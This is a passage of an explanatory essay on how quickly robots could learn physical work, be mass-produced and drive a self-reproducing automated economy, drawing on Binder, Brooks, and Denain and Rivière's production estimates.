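Factories should be the easiest places to automate because engineers can design the building, the machines and the flow of parts together. Industrial arms already position tools with more force and precision than people, and the largest can lift 2,300 kg. But most arms repeat fixed movements. Epoch AI left the large majority of industrial robots out of a review of autonomous robots because they follow scripts or a human operator. Planning and installing an arm can cost several times as much as the arm itself, so firms mainly use arms to make large numbers of the same thing. An AI that could plan the work and adapt to changes would make the same arms useful for many more tasks.

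How hard it is to automate driving a screw depends on the machine. Tan Dapeng, a professor of mechanical engineering, told 潮新闻 that the task is still hard for humanoid robots, because they have to line up the thread and adjust to nuts that are slightly the wrong size. But factories already use automatic screwdriving stations, which detect a crossed thread from the resistance as the screw turns. A person usually places the parts, which is much simpler than driving the screw by hand.

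On construction sites, machines already do most of the digging and lifting, while people tie reinforcing bars, join buried pipes and guide hanging steel into place. No standard robot does these jobs, and Binder says this is because no controller is clever enough to make one worth building. He imagines, for example, a boom lift with robot arms in place of the basket. The parts exist, so the idea is plausible, but nobody has shown that the arms would survive years of dirt, rain and rough handling.

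Maintenance often means reaching into places designed for people. Binder is fairly confident that roughly humanoid bodies could do most of it, and much of his evidence comes from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO, a home robot from the company 1X, an operator in a virtual-reality headset had it load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from a fridge and fold laundry.

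If a person can fold a shirt by operating the robot, its motors, joints, grippers and cameras must be good enough for folding that shirt, and any remaining obstacle is in how the robot is controlled. A failure is weaker evidence about the robot's body, because operators usually get little or no sense of force from its hands, and a better controller might succeed with the same body.

Teleoperation is not evidence of autonomy, because the operator supplies the perception and judgement. Gizmodo reports that the judges in Beijing allowed for this by generally giving half credit for practical tasks completed by remote control. A few minutes of folding also cannot show whether the fingers would last for thousands of hours, or whether the robot would be fast enough to be worth using. Binder notes that the humanoid demonstrations he found involved light household work, with no digging or power tools.

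### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are training humanoids on the wrong data. Brooks is an emeritus professor at MIT who has built robots for decades, and his current company makes wheeled robots for warehouses. Figure and Tesla have relied heavily on video of people using their hands, which doesn't record touch or force. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles and tendons also sense force.

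He illustrates the point with two recordings from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fails many times to pick up a match and takes four times as long to light one.

Collecting more video wouldn't solve this problem. Brooks thinks machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because people had already spent decades working out how to record and transmit them while keeping the information that matters. Nobody has done the same for touch, so AI has no large store of touch recordings to learn from. He also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Most learn which movement to make in response to what their sensors detect at that moment, while people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first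 profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away.

Binder agrees that no robot hand matches a human one, but thinks most production work doesn't need a hand that good. The woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match, and some people with permanently numb hands learn to guide them by eye. Some people who have lost an arm farm, weld and do construction work with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers that they open and close with a cable.

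These examples show how much a skilled controller can do with a crude gripper, but they don't quite show that touch is unnecessary. A person with a split hook still feels the weight of a load in the arm and shoulder, and the woman in the video could still sense forces through the rest of her hand. Physical Intelligence's robots are a better test because they have no force sensors. Holson told Scientific American that he had expected the key and the peanut butter to require force sensing. Instead, a camera near the robot's fingers lets it estimate force from how things bend and squash. He said he had "wildly underestimated" what such robots could do. This weakens Brooks's case in particular, because he had cited Holson's tasks as examples of the dexterity humanoids lack.

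Robots are also gaining a sense of touch. Figure has added fingertip sensors and palm cameras to its latest humanoid. A hand from the Singapore company Sharpa has over 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. That is about the number of touch receptors in a human fingertip, but the sensors would have to survive factory work, and an AI would have to learn to use their signals.

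Brooks also makes an objection that is harder to answer with better training. He says nobody has made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use, and that factories still mostly use two-finger grippers and suction cups. If he is right, robots need better hardware as well as better control. The more work engineers can rearrange to suit simple grippers, the less this matters. Brooks is criticising companies that promise humanoids that can do existing jobs without changes to the workplace, whereas Binder expects the workplace to change. Binder's argument is weakest for maintenance and repair, where the equipment is already in place and he relies most on humanlike bodies.

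### Tasks that might resist

Assembling wire harnesses, the bundles of cables that connect the electrical parts of a car or machine, is the clearest example of factory work that is hard to automate. Machines can cut, strip, crimp and tape wires, but none can route a whole harness from end to end. Cables have no fixed shape, nearly every harness is different, and low-wage labour has so far cost less than automation. City News Service reports that humanoid robots will probably not assemble harnesses in car plants for at least another eight years.

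Machines could handle cables better if AI improved at predicting how soft objects move, which recent video models already do increasingly well. Products could also be designed with cable paths that a machine can reach and plugs that it can connect. Redesign would simplify the job, but motors would still need wires, and a machine would have to install them.

Mechanics also do some jobs by feel, such as working on connectors behind flanges or bolts inside cabinets. The Robot Report points out that people can do many such jobs in the dark, using touch and their sense of where their limbs are. Most robot grippers have almost no sense of touch, and a wrist camera is little use when its view is blocked. Binder thinks this kind of work may take the longest to automate. He proposes pulling out the whole faulty module and repairing it on a bench, as airlines and data centres already do. New equipment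 could also have pins that guide each module into place. Replacing modules works only if the robot can reach whatever holds them in.

Work that needs a lot of force looks easier to solve. A person braced against something can push about three times as hard as one standing free, and a light robot also needs bracing to push hard. It could clamp itself to the structure or to a heavy wheeled weight brought by another machine. Industrial arms show that machines can be strong enough. Mobile robots have not yet shown that they can use that strength in awkward places, and the trouble robots had with hammering in Beijing suggests that they also need better control.

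Old equipment combines all of these problems. Every breakdown is different, and pipes or machines installed later may block access. An AGI could diagnose the fault, but a robot would still have to reach it. Owners could keep employing people for this work, or they could replace old machines, although replacement would use up output that could have gone towards expansion. New plants can avoid much of the difficulty through prefabrication, in which a factory builds and tests a complete room of electrical equipment and ships it to the site as a unit. Old equipment would also become less important as industry grew. After three doublings, the original equipment would make up at most an eighth of the total.

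Binder guesses that if we had to automate everything today, a few per cent of tasks would be too hard for machines. This is his own judgement and doesn't follow from the task breakdown.

### What superintelligence would change

A superintelligence would help most with jobs that existing robots are physically able to do but lack the software for. It could probably control a robot arm at least as well as a human operator, notice when a part had slipped, and plan a new job without a team of engineers. If one robot learned a difficult repair, every similar robot could gain the skill through a software update. A superintelligence could also redesign products so that simple grippers could assemble them, so many factories might not need robots with humanlike hands.

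Better control helps less when a robot's body is wrong for the job. Physical Intelligence did not attempt Holson's task of hanging an inside-out dress shirt because its robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. A superintelligence could quickly design a narrower gripper, but a factory would still have to make it. A superintelligence might also infer some forces from a motor's electric current, but it could not recover information that none of the robot's sensors picked up.

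Testing how long robots last would take time. If failures occur at random, engineers would need about 30,000 hours of operation without a failure to be 95% confident that a robot runs for an average of 10,000 hours between failures. A thousand robots could complete that test in 30 hours. But if a bearing typically wears out after 5,000 hours, even a thousand robots would have to run around the clock for about seven months before the problem appeared. Testing with heavier loads or higher temperatures could shorten the wait, and a superintelligence might predict wear more accurately than engineers can now.

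Binder expects engineers to improve the robots during the several years it would take to produce them in large numbers, so the first designs would not have to be perfect. Testing would then add little delay, unless the early robots broke down so often that factories spent much of their capacity replacing them.

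## How quickly robots could first be produced in large numbers

Robots that could do most physical work would be of little use to industry until factories could make them in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling since 2022.

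| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year in 2031, but Denain and Rivière put little weight on this extrapolation. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity, because the machines can't yet do much useful work. The trend for quadrupeds is more reliable, since people buy them to inspect and guard sites. The humanoid trend is still some evidence that production could grow quickly, because manufacturers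 have had little reason to automate production of so few robots and so have plenty of room to improve.

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 differ. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide and Counterpoint Research more than 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). Counterpoint later put third-quarter shipments above 16,000 and the nine-month total above 38,000, according to Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026).

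If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the total for 2026 will be about 54,000, whereas doubling every six months from 16,000 would give 64,000. Counterpoint's third-quarter figure is about 45% above its average for the previous two quarters, which implies a doubling time of roughly eight months. Growth may be slowing a little, but the counts differ too much to be sure.

Most of the third-quarter growth in humanoid robot shipments came from parks, shops and other public places, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The largest manufacturer, AgiBot, expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year. UBTECH plans to ship 5,000 of its Walker S robots in 2026, mainly to car and electronics makers, but most factories and warehouses that use humanoids are still testing them.

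### Targets and deliveries

Some companies can already make thousands of humanoid robots. AgiBot had built 20,000 by September 2026 and shipped 9,700 in the first half of the year, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026).

Tesla's record is a reason to be wary of production targets. In January 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would build 10,000 of its Optimus humanoids that year. A year later, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026), he reported that "several hundred" were in use, mainly for learning. According to supply-chain reports in early September 2026, Tesla planned to make about 1,000 a week by the end of that month and 2,500 a week by the end of the year. On 25 September, Lambert's *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but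 the robots can't generalize* (2026) reported that Tesla was making several hundred a week, that the robots' hands were breaking and that suppliers could not keep up.

In October, Musk said Tesla had installed most of a production line designed for a million robots a year. He expected reaching that rate, about 20,000 a week, to take at least another year, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (2026). Tesla now expects to deliver robots to outside customers around the end of 2027. About a month earlier, International Business Times had reported that Tesla's guidance pointed to limited sales to businesses by late 2026.

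Part of this delay comes from the robot's unfinished design, which would have held up even a perfect factory. Tesla is still changing the hands, whose fingers must be soft enough to hold delicate objects but tough enough not to wear out. The company's missed targets are therefore only weak evidence about how fast it could produce robots once the design was finished. Denain and Rivière assume a finished design and ask how fast production could grow once almost everyone wanted a robot.

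### What sudden demand has done before

One way to estimate how quickly robot production could first scale up is to look at goods that people suddenly needed in huge numbers. The table uses Denain and Rivière's figures to show the factor by which annual production grew each year before and after demand surged. The last column is the second factor divided by the first.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
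|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones flown by onboard camera, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a surge in demand speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. The range excludes rubber, which the US had hardly made before the war, and drones. The drone figure looks too low, because the same report describes production growing from small workshops to over 2 million a year.

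Quadruped robot production doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by the speedup of 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2 to 5.1, or a doubling time of about five to seven months. (The report gives five to eight.) For robotic arms, wheeled robots and drones, the resulting doubling time is 10 to 16 months.

For humanoids, Denain and Rivière imagine that growth first slows until production doubles about every nine months, that production reaches 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, and that demand then takes off. Three years later, factories would be making 10 to 30 million a year. The 2027 figure is realistic, because shipments in the third quarter of 2026 ran at about 64,000 a year, and doubling every ten months from there would bring them to 200,000 a year by the end of 2027.

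Robot production could grow faster or slower than the comparison with wartime suggests. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to their makers than any product in the table, so they would attract more money and effort. But wartime governments could order whole industries to change what they made, and Detroit's car factories switched to making military vehicles.

A boom in one product is also limited evidence of how fast industry as a whole can grow. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, accepts that the US made extraordinary quantities of weapons in a short time and got better at it with practice, but finds that these gains hardly carried over to other products. In manufacturing as a whole, output from a given quantity of labour and capital rose by 3.25% a year from 1929 to 1941, then fell by 0.55% a year from 1941 to 1948.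 The war also interrupted learning in industries such as car-making. So the wartime multipliers show how fast an economy can expand production of a few goods by taking steel, workers and factories from the rest of the economy. Robot production could grow this way at first, but industry as a whole could not.

### Building the factories

The time needed to build factories could hold up robot production. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China would take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though ten to twelve months is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes over two years, although converting an existing car plant in the US can take as little as six to ten months. The Chinese figure matters most at present because Chinese companies shipped more than 97%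 of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

A new factory usually starts well below full output, so these times understate the delay. Tesla is making Optimus in Fremont, California, in the space where it used to build the Model S and Model X. It built the last of those cars in early May 2026 and announced on 21 October that robot production had begun, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that removing the old equipment took 46 days, but the company still has to sort out about 10,000 components and production details. The conversion took less than six months, but if Musk's forecast is right, full production will come at least a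 year and a half after the last car.

The number of factories needed looks more manageable. Agility Robotics hopes its 70,000-square-foot plant, RoboFab, will make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car factory's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year would take 110 million square feet, or about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate it would take 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them.

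These estimates depend on a plant that so far makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. RoboFab also plans to employ 500 people. At the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000 workers, far more than the report's upper figure. Larger factories would presumably need fewer people per robot. But even 800,000 is a modest workforce for an industry that would sell $300 billion of robots a year at $30,000 each. A shortage of assembly workers is therefore unlikely to delay the first ten million robots.

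### The shortage of reducers

Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force, or torque. A robot's knee needs to turn slowly with a lot of torque. A reducer is a set of precise gears between the motor and the joint that trades speed for torque. If the joint turns 50 times slower than the motor, it gets 50 times the motor's torque, minus some lost to friction. A humanoid usually has 20 to 40 reducers, in its hips, knees, ankles, shoulders, elbows and wrists.

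Denain and Rivière calculate how many humanoids each year's supply of a part could support:

humanoids per year = world output of the part / number of parts per humanoid.

Planetary reducers suit heavily loaded joints such as thighs, and the world makes about 3 million of them a year. At six per robot, that is enough for 500,000 humanoids a year.

| Type of reducer | World output per year | Needed per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year |
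|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times humanoid output in 2025. If production doubled every eight months from its rate in the third quarter of 2026, it would reach this limit in about two years. The calculation assumes that every reducer in the world goes into a humanoid, but other machines need reducers too, so the real limit is lower.

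More complex hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's latest Optimus has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and Denain and Rivière say that copying this design widely could triple the number of reducers per robot. If each robot needed three times as many of every type of reducer, present supply would be enough for only about 170,000 humanoids a year. Finger joints also use much smaller reducers, which existing suppliers may not be able to make in large numbers. Lambert reports that Tesla's engineers already doubt the reliability of their custom gears. But warehouses and light factories may not need such complex hands.

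Manufacturers can also make more reducers. The gears have to be accurate to micrometres, rather than nanometres as with chips, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already expanding quickly and accepting low profits, and their suppliers and customers are close by. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on current plans. They think output could grow 10 to 30 times if demand rose sharply, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

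Other parts would run short later. Present supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, would be enough for 1.25 million humanoids a year, and supplies of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. But even a part that is plentiful worldwide may not reach the factory that needs it. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* lists China's limits on rare-earth magnet supplies among Tesla's unsolved problems.

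### Production by 2030

Denain and Rivière use these limits to estimate annual robot production at the end of 2030, again assuming that demand takes off at the end of 2027. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years for humanoid production to grow rapidly. Making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer supply grows fast and the factories open on schedule. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably simple designs. Their central estimate for quadrupeds, which are easier to make, is 8 to 15 million a year.

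The plausible range for humanoids is below the 10 to 30 million suggested by past surges in demand. That makes it more credible, because wartime growth rates don't account for a shortage of reducers. The range still depends on a robot good enough to create the demand, and nothing in the report shows that one will exist by the end of 2027.

The report also assumes that human engineers and managers run the expansion, and it mostly sets aside the possibility of robots building robots, so its estimates are best read as a baseline for what people could do without superintelligence. Denain and Rivière think robots would shorten the later stages, once many capable ones were at work. Binder models an economy with AGI and gets a somewhat higher figure, with robot production rising from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years.

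### What a robot would cost, and what it could earn

Demand on this scale would require cheap robots. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from a price of about $100,000 and output of about 10,000 humanoids a year. He assumes that cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar power. A thousandfold increase in production is about ten doublings, so the cost would be

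$100,000 × 0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ $10,700,

which he rounds to $10,000.

The projected cost depends heavily on the learning rate. Todd says estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. Ten doublings would cut the cost only to about $60,000 at 5%, but to about $600 at 40%, which is probably less than a humanoid's materials would cost. He counts doublings in annual production, while learning rates normally refer to doublings in the total number of units ever made, but this makes little difference when production is growing this fast.

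Some humanoids are already far cheaper than his starting point. RethinkX's *How much will robots cost in the future* lists Unitree's G1 at about $16,000 and 1X's NEO at $20,000. But the G1 is child-sized, and a full-size Optimus still costs considerably more to build than Tesla's target of $20,000 to $30,000. Forethought cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that robot costs had recently fallen by 40% a year, compared with an earlier forecast of 15–20%. Binder expects a humanoid to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars.

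Even at that price, a good robot would be a bargain. Binder considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It saves $30 × 168 = $5,040 a week, so it pays for itself in about six weeks. Todd reached a similar conclusion by estimating the cost per hour. A $10,000 robot that works nonstop for three years costs about $0.40 an hour, maintenance roughly doubles this, and electricity adds about three cents. He thought running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, but expected this to fall by about two-thirds every year.

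The six-week figure assumes that the robot works as fast as a person, needs no supervision and has useful work to do day and night. It also leaves out installation, repairs and the cost of the AI. If the robot worked at a quarter of a person's speed, as some garment robots do now, it would take about 24 weeks to pay for itself. Robots can't yet do many other jobs. Epoch AI finds that for most tasks that involve handling or assembling objects, robots are still largely confined to the lab.

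The robot must also last through six weeks of nonstop work, or about 1,000 hours. One of the problems Musk listed in October was keeping Optimus from wearing out after a month of use. A robot that failed after a month would have saved $21,600, less than it cost. RethinkX cites industry estimates that a warehouse humanoid can pay for itself in under six months at a price of $20,000, and generally well within two years. Those payback times seem more realistic for the next few years and would still make robots an excellent investment.

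If robots paid for themselves quickly, people would want to buy them, but factories might not be able to expand production as quickly. Production can't double every six weeks if a new factory takes six months to build. The payback time would also lengthen as robots became common, because they would drive down the price of the work they do. Robots are also only a small part of the capital that an automated economy would need.

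### A billion robots a year

Todd suggests that converted car factories could be making about a billion humanoid robots a year, perhaps in under five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 billion kg in total. If half of that capacity by weight went into 80 kg robots, it would produce about 840 million a year.

Estimating from floor space gives a much lower number. If car factories make 0.1 cars per square foot a year, the world's car factories cover about 900 million square feet. At the density that Denain and Rivière assume for robots, the same factories could make about 80 million humanoids a year. Weight is probably the worse guide, because much of a car is plain sheet metal and a humanoid is mostly joints, motors and electronics. One reader objected to Todd that factories depend on several layers of suppliers, and that robots need far more precise assembly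 than cars and would each have to be calibrated. This reader expected the whole process to take 20 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, one speaker expects getting from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion cost-effective robots to take 10 to 20 years, pointing out that Waymo's self-driving taxis work but will still take years to spread.

Neither of these forecasts allows for much help from AI. Another commenter on Todd's post guessed that humanoid production would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. By the commenter's reckoning, aircraft production rose about tenfold in a year or two during the Second World War. If people treated humanoids as the key to winning a war, they might increase production tenfold every year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. The commenter expects a superintelligence to be faster because it could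 learn from decades of company records instead of by trial and error. The commenter imagines it taking a week to plan how to refit existing factories to make a million robots a year, and six months to carry out the plan. SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as Blue Origin, which suggests better management could remove much of the usual delay.

The wartime part of this argument is too optimistic. No product in Denain and Rivière's table grew as much as fivefold a year. Raising production from the present 64,000 humanoids a year to a billion would take over six years at the growth rate of synthetic rubber, the fastest in the table, and more than nine at that of fighter planes.

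Making a million robots a year after six months is easier to believe. Tesla took less than six months to convert its Fremont plant and install most of the equipment for a million a year. Tesla expects to spend another year getting the line up to speed. A superintelligence would have to avoid that delay, but it should be good at that kind of problem. It would also need twice the present supply of planetary and cycloidal reducers, or a design that used fewer of them.

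Getting from a million to a billion in the following six months is much harder. A billion humanoids like today's would need 6 billion planetary reducers a year, 2,000 times current world production. They would also need control chips and about 11 billion square feet of factory space, twelve times that of the whole car industry. Most of these factories would be new, and other factories would first have to make their machine tools. If each factory took six to nine months to build, there would be time for one round of construction in the year, or two at most.

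If superintelligence could make construction five times faster, there would be time for six to ten rounds. But the SpaceX comparison may exaggerate the possible speedup, because six to nine months already assumes a fast builder with unlimited money, which leaves less wasted time to remove. Cruder robots would help more. Others in the same discussion suggested accepting machines that work slowly, stay plugged in or wear out after a year. A superintelligence might also find a joint that is easier to make. The commenter also thought that nanotechnology could make almost any limit obsolete, but this depends on machines that nobody has shown how to build. With known manufacturing methods, a few million humanoids seems a more reasonable guess for the first year, or perhaps tens of millions if car factories everywhere switched at once and reducer supply somehow kept up.

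Robots that could build other robots would not change this first year much. Early production would be limited by the supply of reducers, machine tools and finished factories, and there would be too few robots to speed up that supply. But ten million robots working around the clock could work as many hours as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. That is over 50 times the workforce needed to assemble another ten million robots a year, even using the RoboFab figures, so nearly all the robots would be free to build the mines, power stations and machine-tool factories needed for further growth.

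## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

Robots could multiply only as fast as industry could supply them with machine tools, buildings, metal and electricity, and producing those things takes more of the same. The self-reproduction rate is the fastest steady rate at which the whole economy can grow if all of its output goes into making more of its own capital. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, because von Neumann worked out how to calculate it.

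### An economy with one product

Imagine an economy that makes a single product, which can serve as either machinery or robots. Producing one unit a year takes a stock of 1.25 units of machinery and 0.05 units of robots, and 10% of the stock wears out every year. (These numbers are only an illustration.) If the economy reinvests everything, then

growth rate = 1 / (machinery + robots per unit of yearly output) − depreciation

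= 1 / (1.25 + 0.05) − 0.10 ≈ 0.67 a year,

and output doubles in about 1.04 years. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the first term as the number of machines that a machine can build per year. Here it is 0.77.

If robots cost ten times as much, the economy would need 0.50 units of them instead of 0.05, growth would fall to 0.47 a year, and doubling would take about 1.47 years. If robots were free, growth would be 0.70 a year and the economy would double in 0.99 years, less than three weeks sooner than in the original case. Robots are under 4% of the capital in the original case, so making them cheaper saves little.

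### An economy with many products

Real industries can't turn cement into lathes, so the calculation has to follow each product separately. With no consumption and no foreign trade, each product has three uses: other industries use it up as a material, it replaces worn-out capital, or it becomes new capital. Output must equal the sum of the three:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*.

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. For each unit of an industry's output, *A* is the amount of each product it uses up, *D* is the amount it needs for replacements, and *K* is the amount it must own as capital. Every industry grows at the same rate, *g*, so the mix of products never changes. Economists call this balanced growth.

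Finding *g* is an eigenvalue problem. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular mix without changing its proportions. Here, the matrix converts a list of outputs into the production needed to build all the capital behind them, including the materials and the materials for making those materials. Its largest eigenvalue is the number of years of output it would take to build the economy's capital, and *g* is one divided by that number. Only one mix with a positive amount of every product keeps its proportions under this matrix, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

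An example with two products shows why the mix matters. Suppose nothing wears out, making one unit of machinery a year takes 0.7 units of machinery and 0.4 units of buildings, and making one unit of buildings a year takes 0.6 units of machinery and 0.2 units of buildings. An economy that makes two units of machinery and one of buildings a year then needs 2 × 0.7 + 0.6 = 2 units of machinery and 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1 unit of buildings. Its yearly output equals its capital stock, so *g* is 1 and it doubles in about eight months. If it made equal amounts of machinery and buildings, machinery would grow at only 0.77 a year, and some of the new buildings would stand empty.

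### What Binder calculated

The first part of *The AI industrial explosion* applies this method to the United States. Binder used the government's 2017 input-output tables for 398 industries and official figures for the equipment and structures that industries own and how fast they wear out. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year, and structures lose 2–4%. He added about $7 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities because private industry depends on them. This brought the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

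He assumed that machines do all the work, that nobody invents anything beyond what full automation requires, and that the economy reinvests all of its output. He first calculated the growth rate as if labour were free, then added the cost of the machines that would replace workers. A $30,000 robot body working nearly all the time replaces about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, which is about ten cents of robot for each dollar of yearly wages for physical work. Every worker's replacement also needs computing, for which he used Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. At that level, a $425,000 share of a data centre can replace about 130 workers, which is about five cents of data centre for each dollar of yearly wages.

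The table gives growth rates per year. Each row keeps the costs in the rows above it and adds another.

| | Current operation | Emergency utilisation | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Plus robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Plus costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Plus construction and delivery lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

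Emergency utilisation is the output that plants report they could sustain in a national emergency, running shifts around the clock but still stopping for maintenance and tool changes. Binder expects a robot economy to fall between this level and the last column, since robots could do maintenance faster than people but some stops are unavoidable. The Census Bureau's survey of emergency capacity covers only manufacturing, so for construction he used working hours, which average about 40 a week. Running 168 hours a week would get more than four times as much work out of the same cranes and excavators. That seems optimistic, and the emergency column is the safer guide.

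Equipment might also wear out faster if it ran for longer hours. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rate at emergency utilisation would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using different tables that cover only 45 industries. He set aside Ireland, where multinational companies' accounting inflates output, and the United Kingdom, where the capital figures looked wrong. The growth rate for the other 16 averaged 0.54 a year, a doubling time of 1.3 years. Rates ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The US rate was 0.54, compared with 0.61 in the more detailed tables.

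This check is good evidence that the United States is not a special case, but weaker evidence that the method is right, because every country's result relies on it. It seems unlikely that French industry can reproduce itself almost twice as fast as German industry. Some of that gap probably comes from differences in how statisticians value old factories and machines, so the spread between countries may be a better guide to the uncertainty than any single figure. The data did not include China, which makes nearly all of the world's humanoids.

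### How much the price of robots matters

At current operating hours, counting the resources needed to provide robots and computing lowers the estimated growth rate from 0.61 to 0.56 a year. If they required no resources, the economy would double only about five weeks sooner. In the fastest-growing economy that Binder finds, making robots accounts for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

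If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, growth at current hours would fall to 0.33 a year, with a doubling time of 2.1 years. At emergency utilisation, growth would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, with a doubling time of 1.5 years. The rate falls by about two-fifths in both cases, so Binder's later claim that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference is too strong. These figures also leave out construction lags and costlier mining, which would slow growth further. But the economy would still double many times faster than any economy does today.

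The tenfold case also covers robots that are slow and fairly expensive. If robots worked at a quarter of a person's speed, as some garment robots do now, industry would need four times as many. If each one also cost $75,000 instead of $30,000, the total cost of robot bodies would be ten times Binder's central figure. An economy could therefore grow quickly even with such robots, as long as they could do all the work.

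Computing costs are much less certain. Carlsmith's plausible range for matching a brain spans four orders of magnitude, and Binder's pessimistic case is only one order of magnitude from the central estimate. If computing cost a thousand times the central estimate, the same $425,000 of data centre would replace about an eighth of a worker, and chips would hold back growth far more than robot bodies. Binder, replying to a reader under the username djbinder, accepted that costs this high could be a strong drag on growth, but he did not expect them to stay that high for long.

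People often use "fast-replicating robots" to mean two things, which have different effects in these results. Replacing human workers with machines could raise the limit on growth from a few per cent a year to tens of per cent. Once machines do all the work, making robots cheaper or quicker to copy adds little, because the new robots need machine tools and buildings that multiply no faster than before. In the one-product economy, cutting the machinery needed by a tenth raises growth from 0.67 to 0.75 a year, a larger increase than free robots would bring.

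All of this assumes full automation. Input-output tables can't show whether any of the weak links that Jones and Tonetti stress would remain.

### Waiting for buildings

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and the plant's first output. The average lag is usually about half the construction time, because builders use some materials at the start and others just before the end. A factory that takes a year to build therefore has an average lag of about six months. For the final figures, Binder assumes average lags of six months for structures and one month for equipment.

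A lag between making capital goods and putting them to work matters more when the economy is growing faster. With a six-month lag, the capital that starts work today was made six months ago, when the economy was smaller. At 3% annual growth, the economy was only 1.5% smaller then, so the lag hardly matters. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, it was a third smaller, so a third less new capital starts work today than would without the lag.

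For an economy with one product and no wear, the growth rate with a lag is the solution to

*g* = *a* × e<sup>−*gT*</sup>,

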